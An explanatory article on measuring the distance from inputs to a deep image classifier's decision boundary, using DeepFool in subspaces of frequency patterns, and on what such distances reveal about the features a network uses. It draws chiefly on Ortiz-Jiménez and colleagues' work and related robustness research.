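# Distance to the Decision Boundary and the Features a Deep Network Uses

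## Decision boundaries, distances and features

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "ship". The possible inputs form a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one per class. The surfaces where the regions meet are the classifier's decision boundary.

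A deep neural network learns its decision boundary from labelled examples. Nobody specifies which properties of the examples the boundary should follow, so the network may use unexpected ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but poorly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Its accuracy on scans from the original hospitals did not reveal the problem.

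The distance from an input to the decision boundary may hint at which features a network uses. If a small step in some direction changes the predicted class, the prediction depends on that direction. If even a very long step doesn't change the class, the network is invariant to that direction, at least around that input. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) built a method on this observation to study which features of a dataset image networks rely on.

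### Boundary, margin and subspace margin

For an input x, a network with L classes computes L numbers, f_1(x) to f_L(x), one score per class. Researchers call these scores logits. The network predicts the class with the highest score, so its prediction can switch between class k and class l only where the two scores are equal:

B_kl = {x : f_k(x) = f_l(x)}

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use this definition, as do *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). It must be refined when there are more than two classes, because classes k and l may tie at an input where a third class scores higher than both, and crossing B_kl there does not change the prediction. The decision boundary therefore consists only of the inputs at which the two highest scores are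 equal.

The minimal adversarial perturbation of an input x is the smallest change δ for which the network assigns x + δ a different class from x. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures its size by its Euclidean length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This length is the margin of x. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white has length 1, and so does shifting a hundred pixels by 0.1 each.

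The subspace margin adds a restriction. The sample may now move only within a subspace S, which contains every combination of some chosen directions:

margin of x in S = the smallest ‖δ‖ with δ in S and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Here F(x) is the predicted class. S might contain only the coarse patterns of an image, or only a single pixel. Because the subspace margin allows only movements within S, it is never shorter than the margin, and it is infinite if no such movement changes the class.

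### Other quantities called margin

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, point out that researchers use the word "margin" for three different things, often without saying which. One is the distance in input space just defined. Another is the output margin, for which Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, give the formula

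output margin = f_y(x) − max f_j(x) over all classes j other than y

where y is the correct class (they set the value to zero if the network is wrong). This is a lead in score and involves no movement of the input at all. Elsayed and colleagues call the input and output versions "very different" despite the similar names. Anyone can compute the output margin of a deep network exactly from its scores, while the exact distance in input space is out of computational reach. The two can also come apart completely. Doubling every score doubles the output margin, but the ties between classes stay where they were, so no distance to the boundary changes.

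The third quantity is the hidden margin, the distance to the decision boundary measured at a hidden layer. Each layer of a deep network produces a list of numbers, its activations, and the layers that follow can be regarded as a classifier of those activations with its own boundary. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, show that hidden margins depend on the scale of the weights. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves every input's class unchanged but multiplies the distances measured at the first layer by that constant. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide hidden margins by a measure of how widely the activations spread.

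The terminology is still not settled. *Neural Expansion* (2026) uses "margin" for the lead in score and treats the distance to the boundary along a given direction as a separate quantity. In its proof, that distance is roughly the lead divided by the rate at which the lead shrinks in that direction, so the boundary can be close even when the lead is large.

### Distance in a linear classifier

This relation is exact for a linear classifier. With two classes, the difference between their scores is w·x, where w contains one weight per input dimension, if we leave out a constant term that would only shift the boundary. The sign of w·x decides the class, and the boundary is the flat surface w·x = 0.

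Suppose x may move only within S, and let P_S w be the projection of w onto S, that is, the part of w that lies in S. To reach the boundary, the step δ must satisfy w·(x + δ) = 0, so w·δ = −w·x. Because δ lies in S, the part of w outside S contributes nothing to the product, and w·δ = (P_S w)·δ. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, which gives |w·x| ≤ ‖P_S w‖ ‖δ‖. The two sides are equal when δ runs along P_S w, so the shortest step that reaches the boundary has length

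|w·x| / ‖P_S w‖

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state this formula in their appendix. If S contains all directions, the formula becomes |w·x| / ‖w‖, the distance from a point to a plane, and the shortest step is perpendicular to the plane. With more than two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute this distance for every other class and take the smallest.

For example, let w = (4, 0.1) and x = (1, 1), so w·x = 4.1. Along the first axis, the boundary is 4.1 / 4 = 1.025 away, so the first coordinate has to fall from 1 to −0.025. Along the second axis, the boundary is 4.1 / 0.1 = 41 away, so the second coordinate has to fall from 1 to −40. The margin when x can move in any direction is about 1.0247, only slightly less than the distance along the first axis, because the shortest path runs almost entirely along that axis.

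The numerator is the same for every direction, so the ratio between the two distances, 40, depends only on the weights, but the distances themselves also depend on the sample. For x = (0.1, 1) they are 0.125 and 5, and the 5 would look fairly short beside the first sample's 41. It is therefore safest to compare directions at the same samples. Such comparisons also assume something about the spread of the data. If the second coordinate ranged from −100 to 100, a step of 41 would be ordinary, and that coordinate would often decide the class despite its small weight.

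Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that distances to the boundary can be interpreted the same way in deep networks. On this view, a short distance along a direction means that the network uses that direction to tell classes apart, and a long distance means that the network is invariant to it. They also claim that networks create boundaries only where they find features that separate the classes, and they test this by altering the training data and measuring the distances again.

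This is far from obvious for a deep network, because its boundary is curved and no single list of weights determines the distances. The boundary also lies very close to ordinary images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that perturbations averaging about 0.2% of the image's norm were enough to change the class assigned by GoogLeNet, an image classifier. People cannot see such changes, so it seems odd to call them features, but whether they are depends on how "feature" is defined.

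### Features in the data, features in use and patterns people see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature broadly, as any function that turns an input into a number. The function might measure how furry an animal in a picture is, or how far the input lies along some direction. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f rescaled to mean zero and variance one, they call f useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that f correlates with the label. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a feature more narrowly, as one that takes exactly as many values as there are classes. In their example, coloured handwritten digits are divided into the classes "below 5" and "5 or above". The digit group is a core feature because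 it always matches the class, and a value assigned at random is a noise feature.

A discriminative feature is a direction or pattern in the data that carries information about the class, whether or not any network has learned it. A used feature is one that affects the output of a particular trained network. Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Three properties separate the two classes in training: shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and location (stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners). A small fully connected network learned to classify them by location. When the objects appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, although the shapes were as clear as before.

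Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, observed a similar preference inside networks. They trained image networks on objects whose colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, then tried to read both properties from the networks' activations. Colour was almost perfectly readable, but shape was much less so, and in some layers it was harder to read than before training. This shows what the activations represent but not how much the output depends on it. The training labels alone, however, gave no reason to prefer colour. Which feature a network uses can also change during training. In the coloured-digit experiments of Li and colleagues, the network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later.

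The features a network uses can differ from those people notice. Most people would sort the stars and moons by shape, which the network ignored. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can also use patterns people can't see. They added a small adversarial perturbation to each training image so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the labels wrong. Networks trained on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that correlate with the classes in real images. A nearby boundary along a change that looks meaningless is therefore compatible with the hypothesis.

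A network's output can be sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the class in a given image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built images from two blocks in random order, one with a digit that determines the class and one with a patch that carries no information about it. In standard networks, the predicted score was highly sensitive to small pixel changes in both blocks. Their explanation is that the digit is in the other position in other images, so the network has to respond to both positions.

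### Noise directions and empty directions

Directions that carry no information about the class come in two kinds, which training treats differently. In a noise direction, the data vary independently of the class. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues construct an example with 100 dimensions. In one direction, the value is ε for one class and −ε for the other. In the remaining 99, the values are random, with standard deviation σ and the same distribution for both classes.

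Both classes occur all along a noise direction, so the training samples give evidence against relying on it. Because that evidence is finite, a trained classifier will usually still depend on the direction slightly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculate how much for a linear classifier after one training step from zero weights. Each weight is then the sum, over the N training samples, of the coordinate times the label. In the discriminative direction every term equals ε, so the sum is Nε. In a noise direction the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about σ√N. With N = 10,000, ε = 5 and σ = 1, the discriminative weight is 50,000 and a typical noise weight is about 100, so the boundary is about 500 times farther away along a single noise direction. Even a classifier that has found the right feature should therefore have a long but finite distance to the boundary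 along a noise direction.

An empty direction is one in which the training data do not vary. Mouton and colleagues mention the border pixels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which are black in every training image. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the second coordinate were zero in all training samples. The weights (4, 0.1) and (4, 10) would then give every sample the same score and fit the data equally well. At x = (1, 0), the boundary lies 40 away along the second axis with the first set of weights, but only 0.4 away with the second. That is shorter than the distance of 1 along the first axis, the direction that separates the classes. A short distance along an empty direction is not evidence of a discriminative feature, and whether it occurs depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm.

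### Adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to an input in order to cause a classifier to err. It need not be the smallest such change, so if it flips the class of a correctly classified input, its length is an upper bound on the margin. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses attacks on networks to obtain this bound.

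Adversarial training builds such perturbations into learning. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training samples. Adversarial training first shifts each sample, within a small permitted distance, so as to raise the loss as far as possible, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the shifted samples. In the notation of Ilyas and colleagues, it minimises the average of

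max L(x + δ, y) over all permitted shifts δ

where L is the loss. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so in practice the algorithm takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss. Around the test images that Paiton and colleagues examined, adversarially trained networks had a more distant and flatter boundary than networks with ordinary training.

In the linear example, the worst shift is easy to find because it lies along w. Nearly all of it therefore falls on the first coordinate, along which the boundary is closest. If shifts can be up to 0.5 long, the worst one lowers the score of x = (1, 1) from 4.1 to about 2.1.

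## Measuring the distance to the boundary along chosen directions

For a linear classifier, a single division gives the distance to the boundary in any subspace. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers search for a nearby point where the class changes and measure the distance to it. The measured distance depends on the search method and the directions it allows.

### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

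The boundary of a deep network bends, and the inputs that belong to other classes may form many separate regions around a sample. Computing the margin exactly requires finding the nearest region and ruling out any nearer one. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that for ReLU networks, deciding whether the class changes anywhere within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so finding an input that changes the class can be as hard as finding values that make a formula true. Nobody knows a fast general method for that problem.

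The proof concerns the worst case and uses networks built for the purpose, so the problem could be easier for trained networks. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an exact solution as taking too much computation to be practical for large networks with ordinary training.

### DeepFool in a subspace

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate subspace margins with a modified version of DeepFool, the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed to find small adversarial perturbations. At each step, DeepFool approximates the network near the current point with a linear classifier and moves to that classifier's boundary.

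Let k be the class that the network assigns to the sample, and let ∇f_j be the gradient of the score f_j, which lists how fast the score changes with each input value. To search within a subspace S, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For every other class j, compute the lead of class k, f_k − f_j, and the gradient of this lead at the current point.
2. Project each gradient onto S, which removes the directions in which the sample may not move.
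3. Divide each lead by the length of its projected gradient. The result estimates the distance to the boundary with class j:

   (f_k(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖P_S(∇f_k(x) − ∇f_j(x))‖

4. Take the class with the smallest estimate and move by that distance in the direction opposite to its projected gradient.

The search ends when the class changes, and the length of the total displacement is the estimated margin. Because the steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the displacement by 1.02.

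The expression in step 3 is the formula for a linear classifier with the gradient of the lead in place of the weights. Some studies apply it only once, as a first-order estimate of the distance. Suppose the lead is x₁² − 4 and the sample has x₁ = 3 and can move only along the first axis. The boundary is at x₁ = 2, so the true distance is 1. The lead at the sample is 5 and its gradient is 6, so the first estimate is 5/6, or about 0.83. This is too short because the lead shrinks more slowly closer to the boundary. The second step adds 0.16 and the third 0.006, for a total very close to 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes, the procedure is Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function.

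A crossing found in this way gives an upper bound on the true distance, because any perturbation that changes the class does. A first-order estimate is not a bound, as the 0.83 in the example shows.

How close the upper bound comes to the true distance depends on the search. DeepFool always moves toward the boundary that looks nearest from the current point, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it may miss the shortest displacement. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) identifies two ways its result can be too long. The end point may lie well inside the other class, which is easy to correct by shortening the displacement until it only just changes the class. The displacement may also not be perpendicular to the boundary, in which case a shorter one exists in a slightly different direction.

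A short measured distance proves that the boundary is near, but a long one may mean either that the boundary is far away or that the search missed a nearer crossing. Claims that a network is invariant to some direction depend on long measured distances, so they require a thorough search.

Implementations also differ in what they measure, so two studies can report different distances for the same network and directions. Mouton and colleagues take only a quarter of each step and keep every input value within the range found in the dataset. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues let pixel values leave the permitted range because they want the distance to the boundary even if the point reached is not a possible image.

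### Other attacks, exact solvers and lower bounds

Algorithms that search for adversarial perturbations are called attacks. Many of them, including projected gradient descent (PGD), which is usually used for adversarial training, search within a fixed radius. If the class changes, the boundary lies within that radius, but the attack doesn't look for the nearest crossing, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reject such attacks. PGD can still be used to measure distance, but this takes more computation. Marro and Lombardi ran it repeatedly to narrow down the smallest radius at which it succeeded.

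The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a short displacement directly, using gradient descent to minimise the displacement's size plus a penalty that applies until the class changes. It tries different weights for the penalty. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues consider the attack slower and harder to tune than DeepFool.

An exact solver can find the true margin of a small ReLU network. Such a network is linear across any set of inputs for which the same units output zero. MIPVerify, the solver that Marro and Lombardi used, treats each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable in an optimisation problem and rules out whole groups of state combinations at once. Even so, their study took about 45,000 hours of processor time for networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The solver did not find the exact distance for 12% of the images from MNIST and 16% of those from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour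 photographs in ten classes. For one network with only 11,330 parameters, it failed on 44%.

Other methods compute a certified lower bound, a distance within which the class provably doesn't change. The true margin lies between this lower bound and the distance found by an attack, although the gap between the two can be wide. A lower bound would be more direct evidence for claims of invariance, because it would rule out a nearer crossing. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use only DeepFool, which is an attack.

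### How accurate the estimates are

Marro and Lombardi compared the distances found by seven attacks with the exact distances on about 2,250 images from each dataset. For each dataset, they trained three network designs in three ways (ordinary training and two forms of adversarial training), which gave nine networks. The table shows how much each attack overestimated the distance on average, and the first row uses the shortest distance found by any of the seven.

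| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD with a search over radii | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| A single gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but worse than both PGD and Carlini-Wagner on MNIST. A straight-line fit between the combined estimates and the exact distances explained more than 99% of the variation on average. An error this consistent is tolerable when comparing distances, since an attack that always overestimated by 10% would leave every ratio unchanged.

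These figures don't transfer directly to subspace margins. Marro and Lombardi measured the size of a perturbation by the largest change to any single pixel value, not by its Euclidean length, and their attacks could change the image in any direction. Their networks were also tiny by current standards. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly. The comparison also excludes images for which the solver could not finish, and attacks may do worse on those.

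One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked whether their results might be an artefact of DeepFool, since its error might depend on how discriminative a direction is, and whether another attack would give the same results. A second reviewer complained that the paper did not explain the choice of DeepFool. In the published version, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that DeepFool is among the most efficient methods for finding minimal perturbations and that more complex attacks generally find very similar ones. The first reviewer raised the paper's rating after the authors' reply but kept some concerns about confounding factors.

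The answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the paper does not repeat the subspace measurements with a second attack. Marro and Lombardi's results suggest that the reviewer had a point. In all six of their network designs, the combined attacks overestimated the distance more after standard adversarial training than after ordinary training, by 8.8% compared with 4.5% in the most extreme case. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away, so the error may well grow with distance. If the same happens in subspaces, DeepFool would exaggerate the contrast between near and far directions. But an error of this size could not make the boundary appear several times farther away in some directions than in others, and the hypothesis about features relies mostly on contrasts that large.

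### Choosing the directions

The discriminative directions of real images aren't known beforehand, so the experimenter has to choose a set of directions to measure along. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 patterns in each colour channel. They form a square table, with the coarsest pattern at the top left and the finest at the bottom right.

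Each subspace consists of all combinations of the patterns in one K × K block of this table. The block starts at the top left and slides down the diagonal in steps of T places, which gives a sequence of subspaces from low to high frequency. For CIFAR-10, K is 8 and T is 2, so neighbouring blocks share 36 of their 64 patterns and their measurements are far from independent. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, both K and T are 16 and the blocks don't overlap. The 14 blocks on the diagonal contain only one fourteenth of all patterns and leave out, for example, those that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also measured blocks on a grid across the whole table and found similar trends.

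They give three reasons for using DCT directions. These patterns approximate the directions in which natural images vary independently, earlier work on robustness to different frequencies had used them, and in practice they seem well aligned with the features of these datasets. One reviewer named the reliance on DCT directions as the paper's main limitation. Mouton and colleagues instead used principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most.

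The set of directions limits what a measurement can reveal. Suppose that a linear classifier relied on a single pixel. That pixel contains all frequencies in similar amounts, so the distance would be about the same in every DCT block, and the measurements would not identify the pixel. If the directions were individual pixels instead, the distance would be much smaller along that pixel than along the others.

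### Distances in random subspaces

A random set of directions hides features of every kind. By the formula for a linear classifier, restricting the movement to S multiplies the distance by ‖w‖ / ‖P_S w‖. Let S be a random subspace with m of the D dimensions. No dimension is special, so on average S contains a share m/D of the squared length of w. The distance therefore grows by a factor of about

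√(D/m)

For m = 3 and D = 100, the factor is about 5.8. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues print the fraction inverted, which would make the factor 0.17. That is impossible, since restricting movement can't bring the boundary closer.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already found the factor √D for linear classifiers and a single random direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to subspaces of any dimension and to curved boundaries. They also bounded how far a single random subspace can deviate from the rule. The deviation is small for subspaces of 250 or more dimensions but can be large for those with few. For a two-class linear classifier with m = 3 and D = 100, their bounds guarantee only that the factor lies between about 2.6 and 26 with at least 90% probability.

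Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the synthetic dataset with one discriminative direction and 99 noise directions. The median distance to the boundary was 2.49 along the discriminative direction and 12.08 in a random three-dimensional subspace, 4.9 times as far. In a three-dimensional subspace that excluded the discriminative direction, it was 193. The boundary was much closer in the random subspace because that subspace contained a small part of the discriminative direction.

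For a deep network, the rule requires the boundary to be nearly flat over the distance searched. A smaller subspace requires a flatter boundary because the search travels farther before reaching it. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point, with a smaller ball meaning stronger curvature. They could not measure this curvature reliably in so many dimensions, so they tested the rule itself. On four image networks, with 1,000 images each and a new random subspace for every image, the average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even when the subspace had only 1% of the input dimensions.

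This test also helps answer the reviewer's question about DeepFool, because Fawzi and colleagues used a similar algorithm to find the distances. If the search had regularly missed nearby crossings in small subspaces, the measured distances should have been well above the prediction. But random subspaces all contain some of the discriminative directions, so the test doesn't cover subspaces where the boundary is exceptionally far away.

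Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT patterns with random directions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The boundary was then about equally far away in every subspace, because each random subspace contains a similar share of each feature.

The rule also provides a baseline. In a random subspace with as many dimensions as one 8 × 8 DCT block on CIFAR-10, the distance to the boundary would be about 4 times the margin. For a 16 × 16 block on ImageNet, it would be 14 times the margin. A block in which the boundary is closer than this contains more than its share of the directions that the network responds to. A finite distance means little on its own. For example, Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from randomly placed and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with about 1/228 of the image's dimensions, and found an invisible change within it that altered the predicted class.

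### Why the size of the gradient cannot replace the distance

Computing the size of a single gradient takes less computation than a search, which needs many gradients, but it may not indicate how close an input is to the boundary. A large gradient means that the output is sensitive to small changes in the input, and Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) show in *Dynamics to decision* that this sensitivity need not be greatest at the boundary.

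They consider two equally common classes whose samples scatter around two centres in the same bell-shaped way, and a network that has learned to minimise its loss perfectly. The best boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Let r be the distance from this surface, positive on one side and negative on the other, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by the variance of the scatter. The network computes one score, whose sign decides the class. The score depends on the loss:

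- With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the score is αr. Its gradient has size α everywhere.
- With the squared difference between the score and a target of +1 or −1, the score is tanh(αr/2). Its gradient is largest at the boundary and shrinks towards zero on both sides.

Both networks have the same boundary, so every input has the same margin in both. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient gives no information about that margin. But if the cross-entropy score is converted into a probability, that probability is most sensitive at the boundary.

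Dividing the score by the size of its gradient, as in the first-order formula, gives exactly r for cross-entropy. For squared error it gives sinh(αr)/α, which is always larger than r. With α = 1 and r = 3, the estimate is about 10. DeepFool would move from 3 to −7 in its first step and stop because the class had changed, with a distance more than three times the true one. Shortening the displacement until it only just crosses the boundary would give the correct distance.

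With three classes, the class probabilities can be less sensitive on the boundary than just to either side of it. Panahi and colleagues place the class centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle and look at points where two classes tie for the highest probability. Sensitivity is lower on the boundary if the tied probability is below about 0.379, which happens near the point where all three classes meet, and highest on the boundary if it is above 0.379. A small trained network showed both patterns.

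These results are for idealised data, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs in large image networks. They do refute a general rule that sensitivity peaks at the boundary. In these examples, the direction of greatest sensitivity at the boundary is still perpendicular to it, so the gradient's direction remains a good guide for a search, even when its size doesn't indicate the distance to the boundary.

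## Experiments that link distance to features

An experimenter who knows the features in advance can more easily test whether short distances indicate which features a network uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore begin with artificial data that contain a single feature and then turn to real images.

### A dataset with one known feature

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the artificial data described earlier, which have one discriminative direction and 99 noise directions. A random rotation spreads the feature over all input values, so a network can't find it by relying on just one of them. They trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 500 units on 10,000 samples. The network has far more capacity than the task requires, and it classified every test sample correctly. They compared it with the linear classifier mentioned earlier, a logistic regression, which minimises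 the cross-entropy loss.

The table shows the median distance to the boundary for 1,000 samples, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Directions in which a sample may move | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The feature alone | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 (36.7–39.9) |
| A 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102.0 (30.7–229.5) | 193.0 (185.0–201.2) |
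| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the whole space | 27.9 (17.2–80.6) | 12.1 (11.6–12.6) |

In both classifiers, the boundary is much closer along the feature than in the noise directions. For the deep network, 95% of the samples are within 3.22 of the boundary along the feature, and 95% are at least 4.85 away in the noise directions. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of these directions, so the median sample must move about twelve standard deviations along them to change class. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network creates a boundary only along the feature and is approximately invariant to the noise.

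The logistic regression's boundary is about 15 times as far away in the noise directions as a whole as it is along the feature. For the deep network, the ratio is only about 5. The deep network therefore depended more on the noise than the linear classifier did, though both were trained on the same kind of data.

The number of directions searched also has a large effect on the measured distance. When the search can combine all 99 noise directions, it finds the deep network's boundary at a distance of 12.36. This is closer than in the random three-dimensional subspace, even though the random subspace contains part of the feature. A fair comparison therefore requires subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

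The measured distance of 2.5 along the feature doesn't match the description of the data. If the feature takes the values ε and −ε with ε = 5, the best boundary is at zero and a typical sample should be 5 away from it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the measured distance as ε/2 but don't explain why it is half of ε. Most likely, ε in the experiment was the gap between the classes, which would put the samples at 2.5 and −2.5.

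The spread of distances in the logistic regression results supports this interpretation. The vector of noise weights in that classifier is about 1/15 as long as the feature's weight, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 should make the distances vary with a standard deviation of about 0.065. About 90% of the samples should then fall between 2.38 and 2.60, which is close to the measured range of 2.39 to 2.60.

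### Why distances along noise directions are finite

A classifier trained on finite data still depends slightly on noise. In the one-step linear classifier of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the feature's weight is Nε, where N is the number of samples, and each noise weight is a random number with mean zero and variance Nσ².

Let S be a subspace with m noise dimensions. The distance to the boundary is |w·x| / (Nε) along the feature and |w·x| / ‖P_S w‖ in S. Dividing the first by the second removes |w·x|, so the sample no longer matters:

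(distance along the feature / distance in S)² = ‖P_S w‖² / (Nε)²

The noise is the same in all directions, so the orientation of S doesn't matter either, and ‖P_S w‖² is the sum of m squared random weights. Divided by their standard deviation σ√N, these weights become standard normal variables. The sum of the squares of m independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, written χ²_m. Hence ‖P_S w‖² follows Nσ²χ²_m, and the squared ratio follows

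(σ² / (Nε²)) χ²_m

The mean of χ²_m is m, so the boundary is roughly (ε/σ)√(N/m) times as far away in S as along the feature. Quadrupling the number of samples doubles this factor, but it remains finite for any finite number of samples.

The proposition that introduces the proof gives the distribution as Nσ²χ²_m, which is a misprint. With the experiment's numbers, this formula would make the boundary more than 150 times farther away along the feature than in three noise dimensions. The median and variance that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues state next to the formula agree with the proof. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, keeps the logistic regression results but leaves out the proposition.

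The theory gives the right order of magnitude but underestimates how much trained classifiers depend on noise. The next table shows how many times farther the boundary is in the noise directions than along the feature. The predictions use the median of the chi-squared distribution, and the measured values are ratios of median distances.

| Noise directions | Theory, ε = 5 | Theory, ε = 2.5 | Logistic regression | Deep network |
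|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions | 325 | 163 | 78 | 41 |
| All 99 dimensions | 50 | 25 | 15 | 4.9 |

Even with ε = 2.5, the logistic regression falls short of the prediction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since for all 99 dimensions the theory puts 90% of training sets between about 22 and 29. The gap more likely arises because the theory covers only one training step, in which every sample counts equally. Further training on the cross-entropy loss gives more weight to samples near the boundary, so the noise averages out over fewer samples and more of it remains in the weights.

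The theory also doesn't explain why the deep network's distances vary so much from sample to sample. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues write that a linear classifier would show similar fluctuations, citing the variance of the chi-squared distribution. But that variance describes differences between training sets. Within one linear classifier, the ratio of two distances is the same for every sample. The logistic regression results show this: the distance in three noise dimensions is about 77 times the distance along the feature at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile.

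In the deep network, the distance to the boundary in three noise dimensions varies more than sevenfold between the 5th and 95th percentiles, while the distance along the feature varies less than twofold. The boundary must therefore bend, or the search must have missed nearer crossings for some samples. The network depends on noise more strongly in some places than in others, which a single median does not show.

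### Distances across frequencies in real images

For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in blocks of DCT patterns, from low to high frequency. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. These included LeNet, a small early design, and the much deeper VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, it was about equally close at all frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer that networks use mainly coarse patterns in the first two datasets and patterns of every frequency in the third. The trends within each dataset were similar across network designs.

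The distance that counts as "far away" depends on the dataset. For MNIST, plots in the supplement to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' paper show median distances of up to about 50 in some directions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images of 28 by 28 pixels can be at most 28 apart, the square root of 784. Two real images therefore can't differ by enough to reach the boundary in those directions, so the network is invariant to them for practical purposes.

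For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median distances to the decision boundary reach only about 15. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so a change of that length, spread evenly, alters each value by about 4% of its range. The network is less sensitive to fine patterns than to coarse ones, but a fairly weak fine pattern can still change its prediction.

The flat profile of CIFAR-10 has no agreed explanation. One reviewer asked whether blurry images might be responsible. Image size may also matter. The finest pattern that fits into 32 by 32 pixels has as many waves across the picture as a fairly coarse one at 224 by 224, so the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 may contain shapes that count as low-frequency in ImageNet. But size alone can't be the reason, because MNIST images are even smaller and show a steep profile. Their simple pen strokes may leave less for fine patterns to add.

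### Swapping low and high frequencies

These profiles don't show whether the data or the network is responsible for them. A convolutional network might be insensitive to fine patterns whatever it learns. To find out, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues exchanged the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. If D(x) is the table of DCT weights of an image x, the new image is

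x′ = D⁻¹(flip(D(x)))

where flip reverses the order of both the rows and the columns. The weight of the coarsest pattern becomes the weight of the finest, and the other way round. The operation loses no information, because repeating it restores the original image, and it leaves the distance between any two images unchanged.

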